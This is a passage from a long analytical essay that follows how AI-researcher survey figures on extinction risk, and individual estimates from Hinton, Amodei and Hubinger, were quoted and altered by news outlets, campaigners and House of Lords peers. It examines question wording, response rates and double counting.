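
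The Examiner kept "5% or greater" but added "superintelligence", a word that doesn't appear in the survey's disaster questions. But the 58 percent probably comes from the outcomes question, where respondents had to assume machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Examiner explained superintelligence as AI becoming smarter than humans, which is close to that assumption. By making the risk depend on such machines, it kept a condition that most other outlets left out.

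### The version on the book's website

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes about as extreme a view of the danger as anyone, but its website has the most accurate version in the table. It gives the share as 48 percent rather than half and quotes the survey's answer option, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Readers can therefore tell which question the figure came from, which they can't do with most of the other versions.

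The site wrongly describes the respondents as 738 conference attendees. The organisers had selected people who published papers at the conferences, and 559 answered this question. The site also leaves out the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. These errors are small compared with the changes made by outlets that weren't campaigning, so the strength of someone's views is a poor guide to how accurately they will report a number.

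### A majority in the House of Lords

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In the debate, Lord Strasburger listed ways in which artificial superintelligence (ASI) could cause disaster, then asked how likely this was. According to Hansard, he began his answer by telling the House that a majority of the researchers in a 2022 survey had put the risk of an ASI causing something "as bad as human extinction" at 10 percent or more.

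This is a good summary in some respects. Strasburger gave the year and the population, and the phrase "as bad as" allows for outcomes other than everyone dying, outcomes that Harris and Tegmark had left out. The weak points are the terms "majority" and "ASI".

Whether "majority" is right depends on the question:

- **Control question:** It is defensible here, though barely. Sundin counts 81 people out of 162 at 10 percent or more, which would be exactly half and so no majority. But with 162 people the median is the average of the two middle answers, the 81st and 82nd from the bottom. If both of those were 10, as seems likely for such a popular answer, at least 82 people gave 10 percent or more. In 2023 the share was 51 percent.
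- **Outcomes question:** It is wrong. The share was 48 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023.
- **General question:** It is wrong again. Of the 149 people who answered in 2022, the one in the middle said 5 percent, so at least 75 said 5 or less. At most 74 can have said 10 or more.

The accuracy of the word therefore depends on a question about the loss of human control, which Strasburger's sentence doesn't mention. He had discussed AI escaping control a minute earlier, so a generous listener could infer that he meant this. AI Impacts itself draws a weaker conclusion from the 2023 answers, that the median estimate of the general risk is 5 percent or more.

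"ASI" is the larger change. Strasburger defined it as AI that is "far superior to the best human brains". The control question was about "future advanced AI systems", with no definition of how advanced. The outcomes question was about machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a lower standard than Strasburger's, because a machine could meet it without being far better than the best of those workers.

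The change could make the risk sound larger or smaller than respondents meant. Some may have been thinking of disasters caused by weaker systems, and they would give a lower probability to disaster from a superintelligence in particular. Others may have doubted that anyone will ever build one, and they would have given a higher probability if the question had told them to assume that someone does. Strasburger's wording could mean either the chance that a superintelligence arrives and causes disaster or the chance of disaster once it exists, and the survey asked for neither.

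Strasburger's next figure is harder to check because he didn't name its sources. He said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5 to 20 percent probability of existential catastrophe. Lord Tarassenko, who spoke next, described the range of expert opinion without numbers. He put Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, at one end and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it is much closer, at the other, with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in between. This is vaguer than a percentage, but a listener could look up each person's views.

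Legislators can also discuss extinction without relying on a survey or a probability. Lord Ravensdale opened a Lords debate on AI on 24 July 2023, four months after the New York Times essay. According to Hansard (2023), he argued from "tail risks" (unlikely but extreme outcomes) and cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who had used the same reasoning to justify spending on climate change. He also compared the arrival of superintelligence to the Spanish fleet reaching the Aztecs.

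Strasburger's speech in London is the only parliamentary use of the figure in the table. In the United States, the Washington Examiner mentioned the survey result alongside the weeks that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had spent hosting experts on AI regulation, but it did not report that anyone had quoted the survey to the senators. Strasburger's speech shows that the figure reached a parliament, but it provides little evidence of how often legislators rely on the figure and no evidence of whether it has changed a vote.

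### Where the speech may have got its wording

The figure may have spread partly through Wikipedia. In May 2023, a sentence in its article began "In 2022, a survey of AI researchers found that", and Strasburger's began "A 2022 survey of AI researchers found that". Both also put the share of respondents above half, while Harris, Tegmark and the essayists all said "half". Wikipedia had "more than half the respondents" and Strasburger had "a majority".

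The rest of Strasburger's sentence doesn't match Wikipedia's. Wikipedia attributed the danger to "our inability to control AI" and called the outcome an "existential catastrophe". It also gave the survey's 17 percent response rate, which Strasburger didn't mention. His description of the outcome is much closer to the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper, which includes the phrases "at least a 10% chance" and "outcomes as bad as human extinction". But that abstract reports the 2023 survey, where the share was between 38 and 51 percent depending on the question, and Strasburger dated his figure to 2022. Someone may have combined the wording from the 2023 survey with the date of the 2022 one.

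The figure may also have reached Strasburger through a campaign briefing. Lord Hunt thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support with the 2026 debate, and Lord Browne of Ladyton said in the 2023 debate that peers had all received briefings beforehand. No evidence links either fact to Strasburger's sentence.

The similarity to Wikipedia could also be a coincidence, because most people would begin such a sentence with "a survey of researchers found that". The copy of the article is more than two and a half years older than the speech, and editors could have rewritten the sentence many times in between. The article's edit history could show what readers saw in January 2026, but not whether Strasburger or anyone who helped with the speech had read it.

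### The aeroplane

The figure often comes with a comparison to flying. Harari and colleagues opened their essay by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10 percent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. The essay then accused technology companies of racing to put all of humanity on that plane. Stuff repeated the comparison along with the number. After giving his figures, Strasburger said that even a 1 percent risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry".

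The plane comparison makes the statistic easy to grasp but changes what it is about. It describes the death of everyone on a flight that is about to leave, while the survey question also included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Aircraft engineers can base a probability on tests and crash records, but the AI researchers had only their judgement.

Sundin objected in 2023 that there was no equivalent of an aeroplane to assess, because nobody knew how to build the superintelligent AI that is supposed to threaten humanity, or even had a blueprint for it. In his view, asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, how safe a jumbo jet would be. They could have imagined such a machine, but they couldn't have known anything useful about its faults.

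This is a good objection to treating the 10 percent as an engineering estimate, but a weaker reason for reassurance. If the Wright brothers couldn't say how dangerous a jumbo jet would be, they couldn't say that it would be safe either, and a passenger who hears that nobody knows has little reason to board. The objection was also strongest in 2023 and weakens as developers get closer to building the dangerous systems.

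The best reply to Sundin is that the comparison is about the burden of proof. Elsewhere in their essay, Harari and colleagues point out that drug companies can't sell a new medicine until they have put it through safety checks. People can support that rule without knowing the exact risk of an untested drug. On this reading, the 10 percent figure is a sign that the engineers can't vouch for the plane, and passengers are entitled to wait until the engineers can.

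Another objection is that the plane comparison leaves out AI's possible benefits, since the passengers gain only the journey. Sundin notes that respondents to the 2022 outcomes question gave an extremely good result a 24 percent chance on average, against 14 percent for an extremely bad one. An operation might be a fairer comparison, since a patient may reasonably accept a 10 percent chance of dying if the illness is worse. Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help to defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis, but answer that the height of a skyscraper doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. Their point about consent also applies to the operation comparison, because a patient accepts the risk for one person, while an AI company accepts it for everybody.

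How much the exact figure matters depends on how much risk a person would accept. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* site, even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Strasburger's limit was lower still. The Washington Examiner reported that Grace had told New Scientist the general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. For someone who would reject even a 1 percent risk, it doesn't matter whether the median is 5 or 10 percent, or whether 48 or 51 percent of researchers gave the higher number.

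If AI researchers gave vastly lower numbers in another format, as the people in the "1 in X" experiment did, Strasburger's 1 percent limit might no longer be a reason to stay off the plane.

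## Attempts to correct the 10 percent figure, and what followed

On 8 March 2023, seven months after the results of the 2022 survey went online and 16 days before the New York Times essay, AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published one of the earliest warnings against misreading it. AI Impacts explained that a median of 5 percent does not mean "5 percent of people", a correction that made the results sound worse. The post charted every respondent's answer to the outcomes question, showing how widely the answers varied. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least an even chance had grown from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022.

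None of the thirteen statements in the earlier table makes exactly the mistake that AI Impacts described, though nobody can say whether the post is the reason. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* made a similar mistake on 4 January 2024, when it reported that nearly 58 percent of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Those 58 percent had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, so Semafor's sentence leaves out researchers who gave it a smaller chance.

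### Two fact checks in spring 2023

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim about "half of AI researchers" in her newsletter in April 2023, eight months after the results appeared, and was not convinced by the survey. Sundin published his fact check on 9 May, about six weeks after the New York Times essay. It began by defining a factoid as "an invented or assumed statement presented as a fact". Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article online the next day.

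Sundin was right that the essay had exaggerated the number of people behind the figure and misdescribed who they were. But the evidence in his article doesn't establish the claim in its headline, "No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk". A claim based on 162 answers is weakly supported but may still be true, and four times as many answers to the same question in 2023 gave much the same result. His objection to the words "kill us" was better founded, because the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

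The *If Anyone Builds It* website and Lord Strasburger both used the 2022 results well after these fact checks, and neither mentioned how few people answered the control question. The website avoids that problem by using the outcomes question, but there is no evidence that its writers chose that question in response to the critics.

### A larger survey

The criticism had a clearer effect on the survey than on the people quoting it. According to Scientific American, Grace's team invited more researchers from more venues to try to address the complaint that too few people had answered earlier rounds. AI Impacts published the results of the larger survey on 4 January 2024, about 17 months after those of the 2022 round.

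Grace and colleagues state that the organisers also preregistered the 2023 survey, publishing the questions and planned analysis before collecting the data. They don't say this about the 2022 survey. Preregistration keeps researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking. It matters less for the risk figures than for a complicated statistical model, because there are few ways to calculate a median. It also can't stop a newspaper or a campaigner from choosing the most striking result from four questions.

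The 2023 survey was much larger than the 2022 one, but it was not an independent replication. The same organisation put nearly the same questions to the same kind of people, so if the wording pushed answers up in 2022, it probably did so again. Its larger sample could show whether the 2022 result was a fluke, and for the control question it evidently wasn't.

The new survey supported the claim about "half of AI researchers" if the claim was based on the control question, but undermined it if it was based on the outcomes question. People who had repeated the claim without knowing which question it was based on couldn't tell whether they needed to correct it.

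### Objections from researchers who received the survey

On 26 January 2024, three weeks after the new results, Scientific American published its criticism under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". The more cautious subheading read that the survey "may have been biased". The article correctly reported the main result, that half of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more, but criticized the questions and the choice of people to survey.

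Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He complained that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that someone will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

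This is a fair description of the outcomes question, but it doesn't explain the survey's results. The three extinction questions contain no such assumption, yet in 2023 the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more was higher on all three (41 to 51 percent) than on the outcomes question (38 percent). If the assumption had been inflating the risk figures, the outcomes question should have had the highest share.

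Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The general question is vague on all three points, but respondents gave higher answers to the control question, which specifies a broad cause. More detail would have made the numbers easier to interpret, but it might also have raised them.

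Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who checked the figure in 2023), said she had ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that busy senior people were underrepresented. Highly cited researchers were indeed less likely to respond, but those who did gave much the same answers as everyone else.

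Her other point was that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Nobody can tell from the survey data whether this affected the results, because people who published only at those conferences did not receive the survey. They might well have given lower probabilities of extinction, or they might have given similar ones and objected to the emphasis.

Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that the question deserved "at least one survey". She answered the suggestion of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

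Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. This criticism is harder to answer because neither a larger sample nor preregistration can address it.

### Open code

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis of the data, along with code that anyone could use. AI Impacts had already made the anonymous answers public. But Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that reproducing the earlier results had meant running pieces of code by hand in an order that nobody had written down.

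The reanalysis changed none of the risk figures, because Adamczewski looked only at the questions about timing. Those answers need much more processing than the risk answers. Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve, and the analyst has to draw a curve through them and then combine hundreds of curves into one. Adamczewski found that the type of curve made hardly any difference to the combined result.

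Adamczewski also treated the questions about every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. This produced a date of 2073, 26 years later than the usual headline date, from the same survey answers.

Adamczewski argued for combining them on the grounds that publishing two dates makes it easier for readers to choose the one that suits them. Adamczewski also checked 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the earlier date and one gave both.

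The same argument applies to the risk figures. If the three extinction questions from 2023 were weighted equally, about 46 percent of answers would be 10 percent or more, and a writer could no longer get "half" by picking the question about loss of control. But the questions differ in substance as well as wording. One is limited to loss of control and another to the next 100 years, so an average would not be the answer to any question that respondents saw.

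When the survey paper appeared in a journal ten months later, it still gave 2047 and 2116 as separate results. Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future rounds.

### Publication in a journal

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, 21 months after Grace and colleagues released it as a preprint, before peer review, and more than three years after the 2022 results. The risk figures were the same apart from rounding. The preprint's abstract said that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the published version rounded this range to between 38 and 51 percent.

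The journal version fixed a smaller mistake. The preprint said respondents expected AI to manage "all but four" of 39 tasks within ten years, then listed six exceptions. The published paper says "all but six". But it still says "greater than 10%" where it should say "10% or more".

The journal paper also covers the 2022 survey in its own right and gives the number of people who answered each extinction question. Anyone checking the "half" claim can now find the 162 answers in a peer-reviewed source.

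Grace and colleagues also compare their results with other teams' surveys. In a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences as the 2022 sample, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues call their results "broadly in line" with such surveys, but note that these differ a lot from each other. The 2019 median is less than half their 5 percent, so the exact figure seems to depend on who runs the survey and when.

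### The claim that only a handful answered

On 31 October 2025, AI Impacts published the FAQ on its methods. The FAQ is mostly a defence of the survey. Grace wrote that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey, and that she wanted to clear them up before the 2024 results came out.

One of these misunderstandings was that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. Respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question, and critics assumed that people who hadn't been shown a version had refused to answer it. Grace replied that 95 percent of respondents in 2023 answered one of the three versions, and 97 percent answered the outcomes question.

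That answers the complaint for 2023, but not for 2022, when fewer than half answered either version. Sundin and Melanie Mitchell were writing about the 2022 survey. Responding to a related complaint about the survey's overall size, Grace suggests that critics may have had only the 2022 round in mind.

Grace also argues in the reply that because every version of the question had a median of at least 5 percent, researchers as a whole must put the overall risk at 5 percent or more. This does not support the slogan "half say at least 10 percent", which still depends on a single version of the question.

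The FAQ understates how much refusals could have affected the results. Grace cites a "tiny informal poll" suggesting that about 10 percent of non-respondents may have stayed away because of their opinions. She thinks this is unlikely, and that the effect would be small even if it were true. But about 15,700 people with working addresses did not respond in 2023, and a tenth of them would be nearly 1,600 people, compared with 2,778 respondents. If they had all responded and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the share of respondents giving it at least 5 percent would have dropped from 58 to about 37 percent, and the median would have been below 5 percent.

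That is a worst case based on a weak poll. People who refuse on principle don't all think the risk is tiny, and one reason they gave for declining in 2024 was that such research might help campaigns to slow AI down. Still, the effect is small only if the refusers' views are fairly mixed, and the FAQ has no data on that.

Elsewhere, the FAQ limits what people can claim from the survey. For example, it acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent. Both a campaigner defending the survey and a sceptic arguing against relying on the exact number could quote the FAQ.

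### A survey with an open question

Researchers at University College London instead asked AI researchers what worried them, without suggesting an answer. They ran their survey in June and July 2024 and first published results in 2025. In a March 2026 paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint archive.

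The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 written answers and sorted each into up to three categories. Existential risk came to 3.4 percent, which the paper's abstract gives as 3 percent. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

One headline could therefore read "Only 3 percent of AI researchers are most worried about existential risk", and another "Half of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similar". Both can be true, even of the same people, although they sound like opposite findings.

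A researcher might be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and also think there is a 10 percent chance that it will end human control of the future. This person would say 10 percent when asked for the probability of disaster, but may well name misinformation when asked for their main worry, because it is happening now and they have seen it. The open question allows only one main worry, so the answers don't show how likely people think the others are. Someone who answers the probability question may never have worried about extinction before reading it.

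The AI Impacts survey shows both patterns. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly came seventh in the list published by Grace and colleagues. Yet the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance. The contrast with the London survey is therefore due at least partly to the questions, not only to who answered them.

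The open answers give sceptics some reason to think that people state such probabilities lightly, since anyone who really saw a 10 percent chance of extinction might be expected to name it as their greatest worry. But people often worry more about likely, nearby problems than about unlikely, enormous ones, so the open answers are weak evidence that the probabilities are insincere.

The 3 percent also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk, while the AI Impacts control question combines all three ideas. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the combined share is between 4 and 8.4 percent, which is still a small minority.

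O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does correct the impression that most AI researchers worry chiefly about extinction, but the 10 percent figure never meant that. They also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The open-ended question gives little support for this conclusion, particularly as 51 percent of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

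The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. That criticism applies more to the headlines than to the survey, since AI Impacts had published a chart of every individual answer in March 2023. In the FAQ, AI Impacts gives the London survey's response rate as 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own.

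That comparison is somewhat unfair. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. Of these, 7,595 started the survey (7.6 percent, the rate their paper reports), 5,318 completed it (5.3 percent), and 4,260 remained in the analysis after checks for completion and consent (4.3 percent). The 15 percent for AI Impacts includes everyone who answered at least one question. If only people who finished are counted, AI Impacts still had a much higher rate, at about 14 percent compared with 5 percent. AI Impacts paid its respondents, while O'Donovan and colleagues offered theirs nothing.

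### Which figure people use now

Nobody appears to have published a full count of how often people cite the 2022 and 2023 results. The closest is Adamczewski's check of 20 academic articles, which was about dates but mentions in passing one article that reported only the extinction risk. The dated examples support two different conclusions.

In January 2024, Semafor, Gizmodo and other outlets led with the new survey's 5 percent figure, probably because the survey was news that week. Nothing in their reports suggests that the 2023 fact checks had persuaded anyone to drop the 10 percent figure, which still appeared in the new paper's abstract.

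Some later writers also cited the newer figure. In July 2025 AlexChalk accurately quoted the 2023 median of about 5 percent for "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction", then asked for other recent surveys "with a similar result". Taken literally, that request excludes any survey that found something different, and citation bias can begin this way even when no one means to mislead.

People arguing for strict limits on AI kept using the 2022 survey. The *If Anyone Builds It* website still quoted the survey's 48 percent figure around 2025, although the same question had produced 38 percent in 2023. In January 2026, two years after the 2023 results came out and three months after the FAQ, Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords about "a majority" in the 2022 survey.

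By then, some people who cited 10 percent weren't quoting a survey. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Corrections to the survey figure don't apply to a personal estimate like that, but the two are easy to confuse when quoted without a source.

A preference for the more alarming number could explain why the website kept its 48 percent. It explains Strasburger's choice less well, because the control question produced a majority in 2023 too. He could have written the same sentence using the newer survey, which had better evidence.

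## Probabilities given by single experts: Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger

Readers can check a retelling of a survey figure against the questionnaire, but they usually have nothing similar for a probability that one expert gives in an interview or a social media post. The expert answers whatever the interviewer asked, often without defining the disaster or setting a deadline, and reporters and politicians fill in those details. Three such numbers are now well known: 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, and more than 10 percent from Evan Hubinger. All three start at 10 percent, so people can confuse them with each other and with the survey figure.

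### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on AI, at first wouldn't give a number. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". News articles often quoted that phrase without the rest of the exchange. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* then supplied the rest.

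By 2024 Hinton was giving a range of about 10 to 20 percent, and in a video from that year he explained how he arrived at it. His own estimate of the existential threat was more than 50 percent, but he said he didn't give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. The range took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. So the number that newspapers quote as Hinton's view is his summary of a group's views, including his own.

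Reports of this range differ on the outcome and the deadline. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that Hinton had "shortened the odds" and now saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (Currier, 2024) reproduces this opening passage. TechSpot quotes Hinton giving the same range, with no deadline, for the chance that AI systems "will take over". A takeover need not kill everyone, so this would normally mean a lower chance of extinction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of another conversation, gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

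Hinton may have used different words on different days, so reporters aren't necessarily to blame for all of this. The date given for the range has also changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, dates it to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, only weeks after he had declined to give CBS a number.

In the remark that TechSpot quotes, Hinton called his range "just a wild guess". When Common Dreams, an American news site, announced a briefing for US senators in September 2026, it gave the figure as a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades, without the caveat.

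### Counting the same opinion twice

Hinton's adjustment is reasonable, because if many well-informed people disagree with him, they may know something he doesn't. But anyone who then combines his adjusted number with those people's opinions counts the opinions twice.

Hinton has described no formula, but suppose his own estimate is 55 percent, four colleagues each say 5 percent, and he gives the average of the five, 15 percent, as his public figure. A journalist who averages the five public figures (15, 5, 5, 5 and 5) gets 7 percent. This average counts the colleagues' opinions twice, once under their own names and once within Hinton's figure. Hinton's own estimate has a weight of only one twenty-fifth, when it should have had one fifth.

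Here double counting lowers the average, and it can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hinton moved his figure towards other people's, so it would be fairly close to theirs even if his own judgement were far from them. A reader who sees 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, 20 percent from Elon Musk and a median of 10 percent from a survey could mistake them for three independent estimates that roughly agree.

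Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is therefore the right figure to quote for what he thinks other people should believe, and his figure above 50 percent is the right one for a collection of separate opinions. The *If Anyone Builds It* site lists experts one by one, so the higher figure, which it labels a personal estimate, is appropriate there. But the site leaves out Hinton's reason for not using that figure in public, so readers won't learn that he considers a much lower number more plausible.

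Such a list also cannot show what experts typically think, because everyone quoted in it had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

An expert's estimate can depend heavily on how disaster is defined. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then at 46 percent. A newspaper could accurately report either number as his estimate of the risk of disaster from AI.

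### Amodei's 25 percent and "destroying humanity"

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In 2023 he gave a range of 10 to 25 percent, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Such an outcome could include a collapse of civilisation that most people survive.

On 17 September 2025 an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Amodei for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance "that things go really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

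Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei presumably meant something similar, since he was answering a question about p(doom), but he had just objected to the term and he chose vaguer words. His two numbers also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a mediocre future. Respondents to the 2022 survey of AI researchers gave the good and bad outcomes together only 81 percent on average, and gave the rest to a more or less neutral outcome. Either Amodei counts disappointing futures among the very bad ones, or he was speaking loosely.

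A later TechRadar article, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, quoted Amodei but also called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". A year after the conference, Axios repeated his original phrase.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted Amodei's estimate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, three weeks before Lord Strasburger quoted the 2022 survey there. In a short debate he had secured on the risks of AI systems, Fairfax told the committee that Anthropic's chief executive "has assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The range dates from 2023, but the outcome he described is closer to Axios' explanation of p(doom) than to anything Amodei said in 2025. Like Lord Hunt later that month, Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support, though that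 doesn't show who chose the wording.

If Amodei meant to include disasters that leave most people alive, his probability for the destruction of humanity must be lower than Fairfax said. Most of Fairfax's argument still holds. He used the number to show that companies are racing ahead despite dangers they acknowledge, and a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly" shows that too. But the broader claim is weaker support for his demand that the government recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat.

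Of the first eight speakers in the debate, only Fairfax gave a probability. The others who wanted strict controls relied on expert statements (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park quoted the statement on extinction risk and said that hundreds of experts had signed it "recently", though they had signed it more than two years earlier. Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because the committee had already heard them. Several peers had evidently prepared from similar material, so the same warning from three of them is little more evidence than it would be from one.

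Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, was sceptical. She cited experts who doubt that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and spent most of her speech on power cuts and polluted data.

### Hubinger's reply, hour by hour

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the post with a time of 12:04 am on 9 September, which is 8:04 pm on 8 September in New York.

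Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly 83 minutes later. The interval can be calculated from the two posts' identification numbers, because X encodes the time of posting in them. Both numbers appear in links on Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

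Newport quotes Hubinger's reply at length in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger spoke for a group when he said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but he gave a probability only for himself: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

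The coverage developed as follows, in New York time:

- At 12:24 am on Wednesday, about three hours after the reply, Ali (2026) summarised it in a note on Substack and kept the word "personally".
- At 1:10 am, the headline of Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026) quoted "AI could kill all humans" without the percentage.
- At 3:33 am, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quoted Hubinger but dated his reply to the day after Coxon's post. The two posts fell on the same date in both New York and London.
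- At 9:00 am came McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, for Fox Business. The title in the browser tab was different and said that a "senior Anthropic official admits" the risk is above 10 percent.
- At 10:35 am, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted the sentence with "I personally think", though she dated Coxon's post to Monday.
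- By 5:00 pm, Slashdot had reposted a BBC report that gave the number as something Hubinger "believes".
- At 5:23 pm, the broadcaster PBS carried an Associated Press report, Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, which didn't mention Hubinger or his number.
- At 7:02 am on Thursday, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. The headline spoke of extinction.

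Most of the reports that gave the number also made clear that it was Hubinger's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) kept the words "I personally", and Axios and Common Dreams both presented the figure as Hubinger's own estimate. Reporters were better at attributing this number than the survey's 10 percent, perhaps because Hubinger's whole statement was short enough to quote and every reporter could see it.

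Most of the changes were in headlines and summaries. "Admits", in the Fox Business title, suggests that the risk is an established fact that the company had kept quiet. The Tom's Hardware headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, starts with the number and doesn't name the researcher. According to the summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade. This combines the "we" from one of Hubinger's sentences with the time frame from the next, and omits the percentage.

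By 17 September, the summary of Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, credited the view to unnamed "people in the artificial intelligence industry", who say AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". That phrase could mean by about 2030, like Coxon's "end of the decade", or by 2036, like Hubinger's "next decade".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also recorded the episode in its monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), mentions the concerns of Anthropic's "alignment lead" but not the percentage he gave.

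### Is Hubinger's number close to the survey's?

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the 2022 survey, calling its 10 percent median for loss of control "close to" his. She reported the survey accurately, including the 5 percent median on the general question, but the two figures she compared are similar only in size.

Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, so a better comparison is the 2023 survey question about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent. No respondent could consistently give a higher probability to everyone dying within ten years, because the broader event includes that outcome. Hubinger's number is therefore more than twice what the median researcher could have said in 2023, and probably many times what that researcher would have said. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so some of those researchers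 may have moved towards his view.

### What Hubinger and Anthropic said next

The BBC reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about what might happen if the technology soon began to improve itself. A reader who saw only his figure of "more than 10 percent" could easily have thought he meant the chatbots already on sale.

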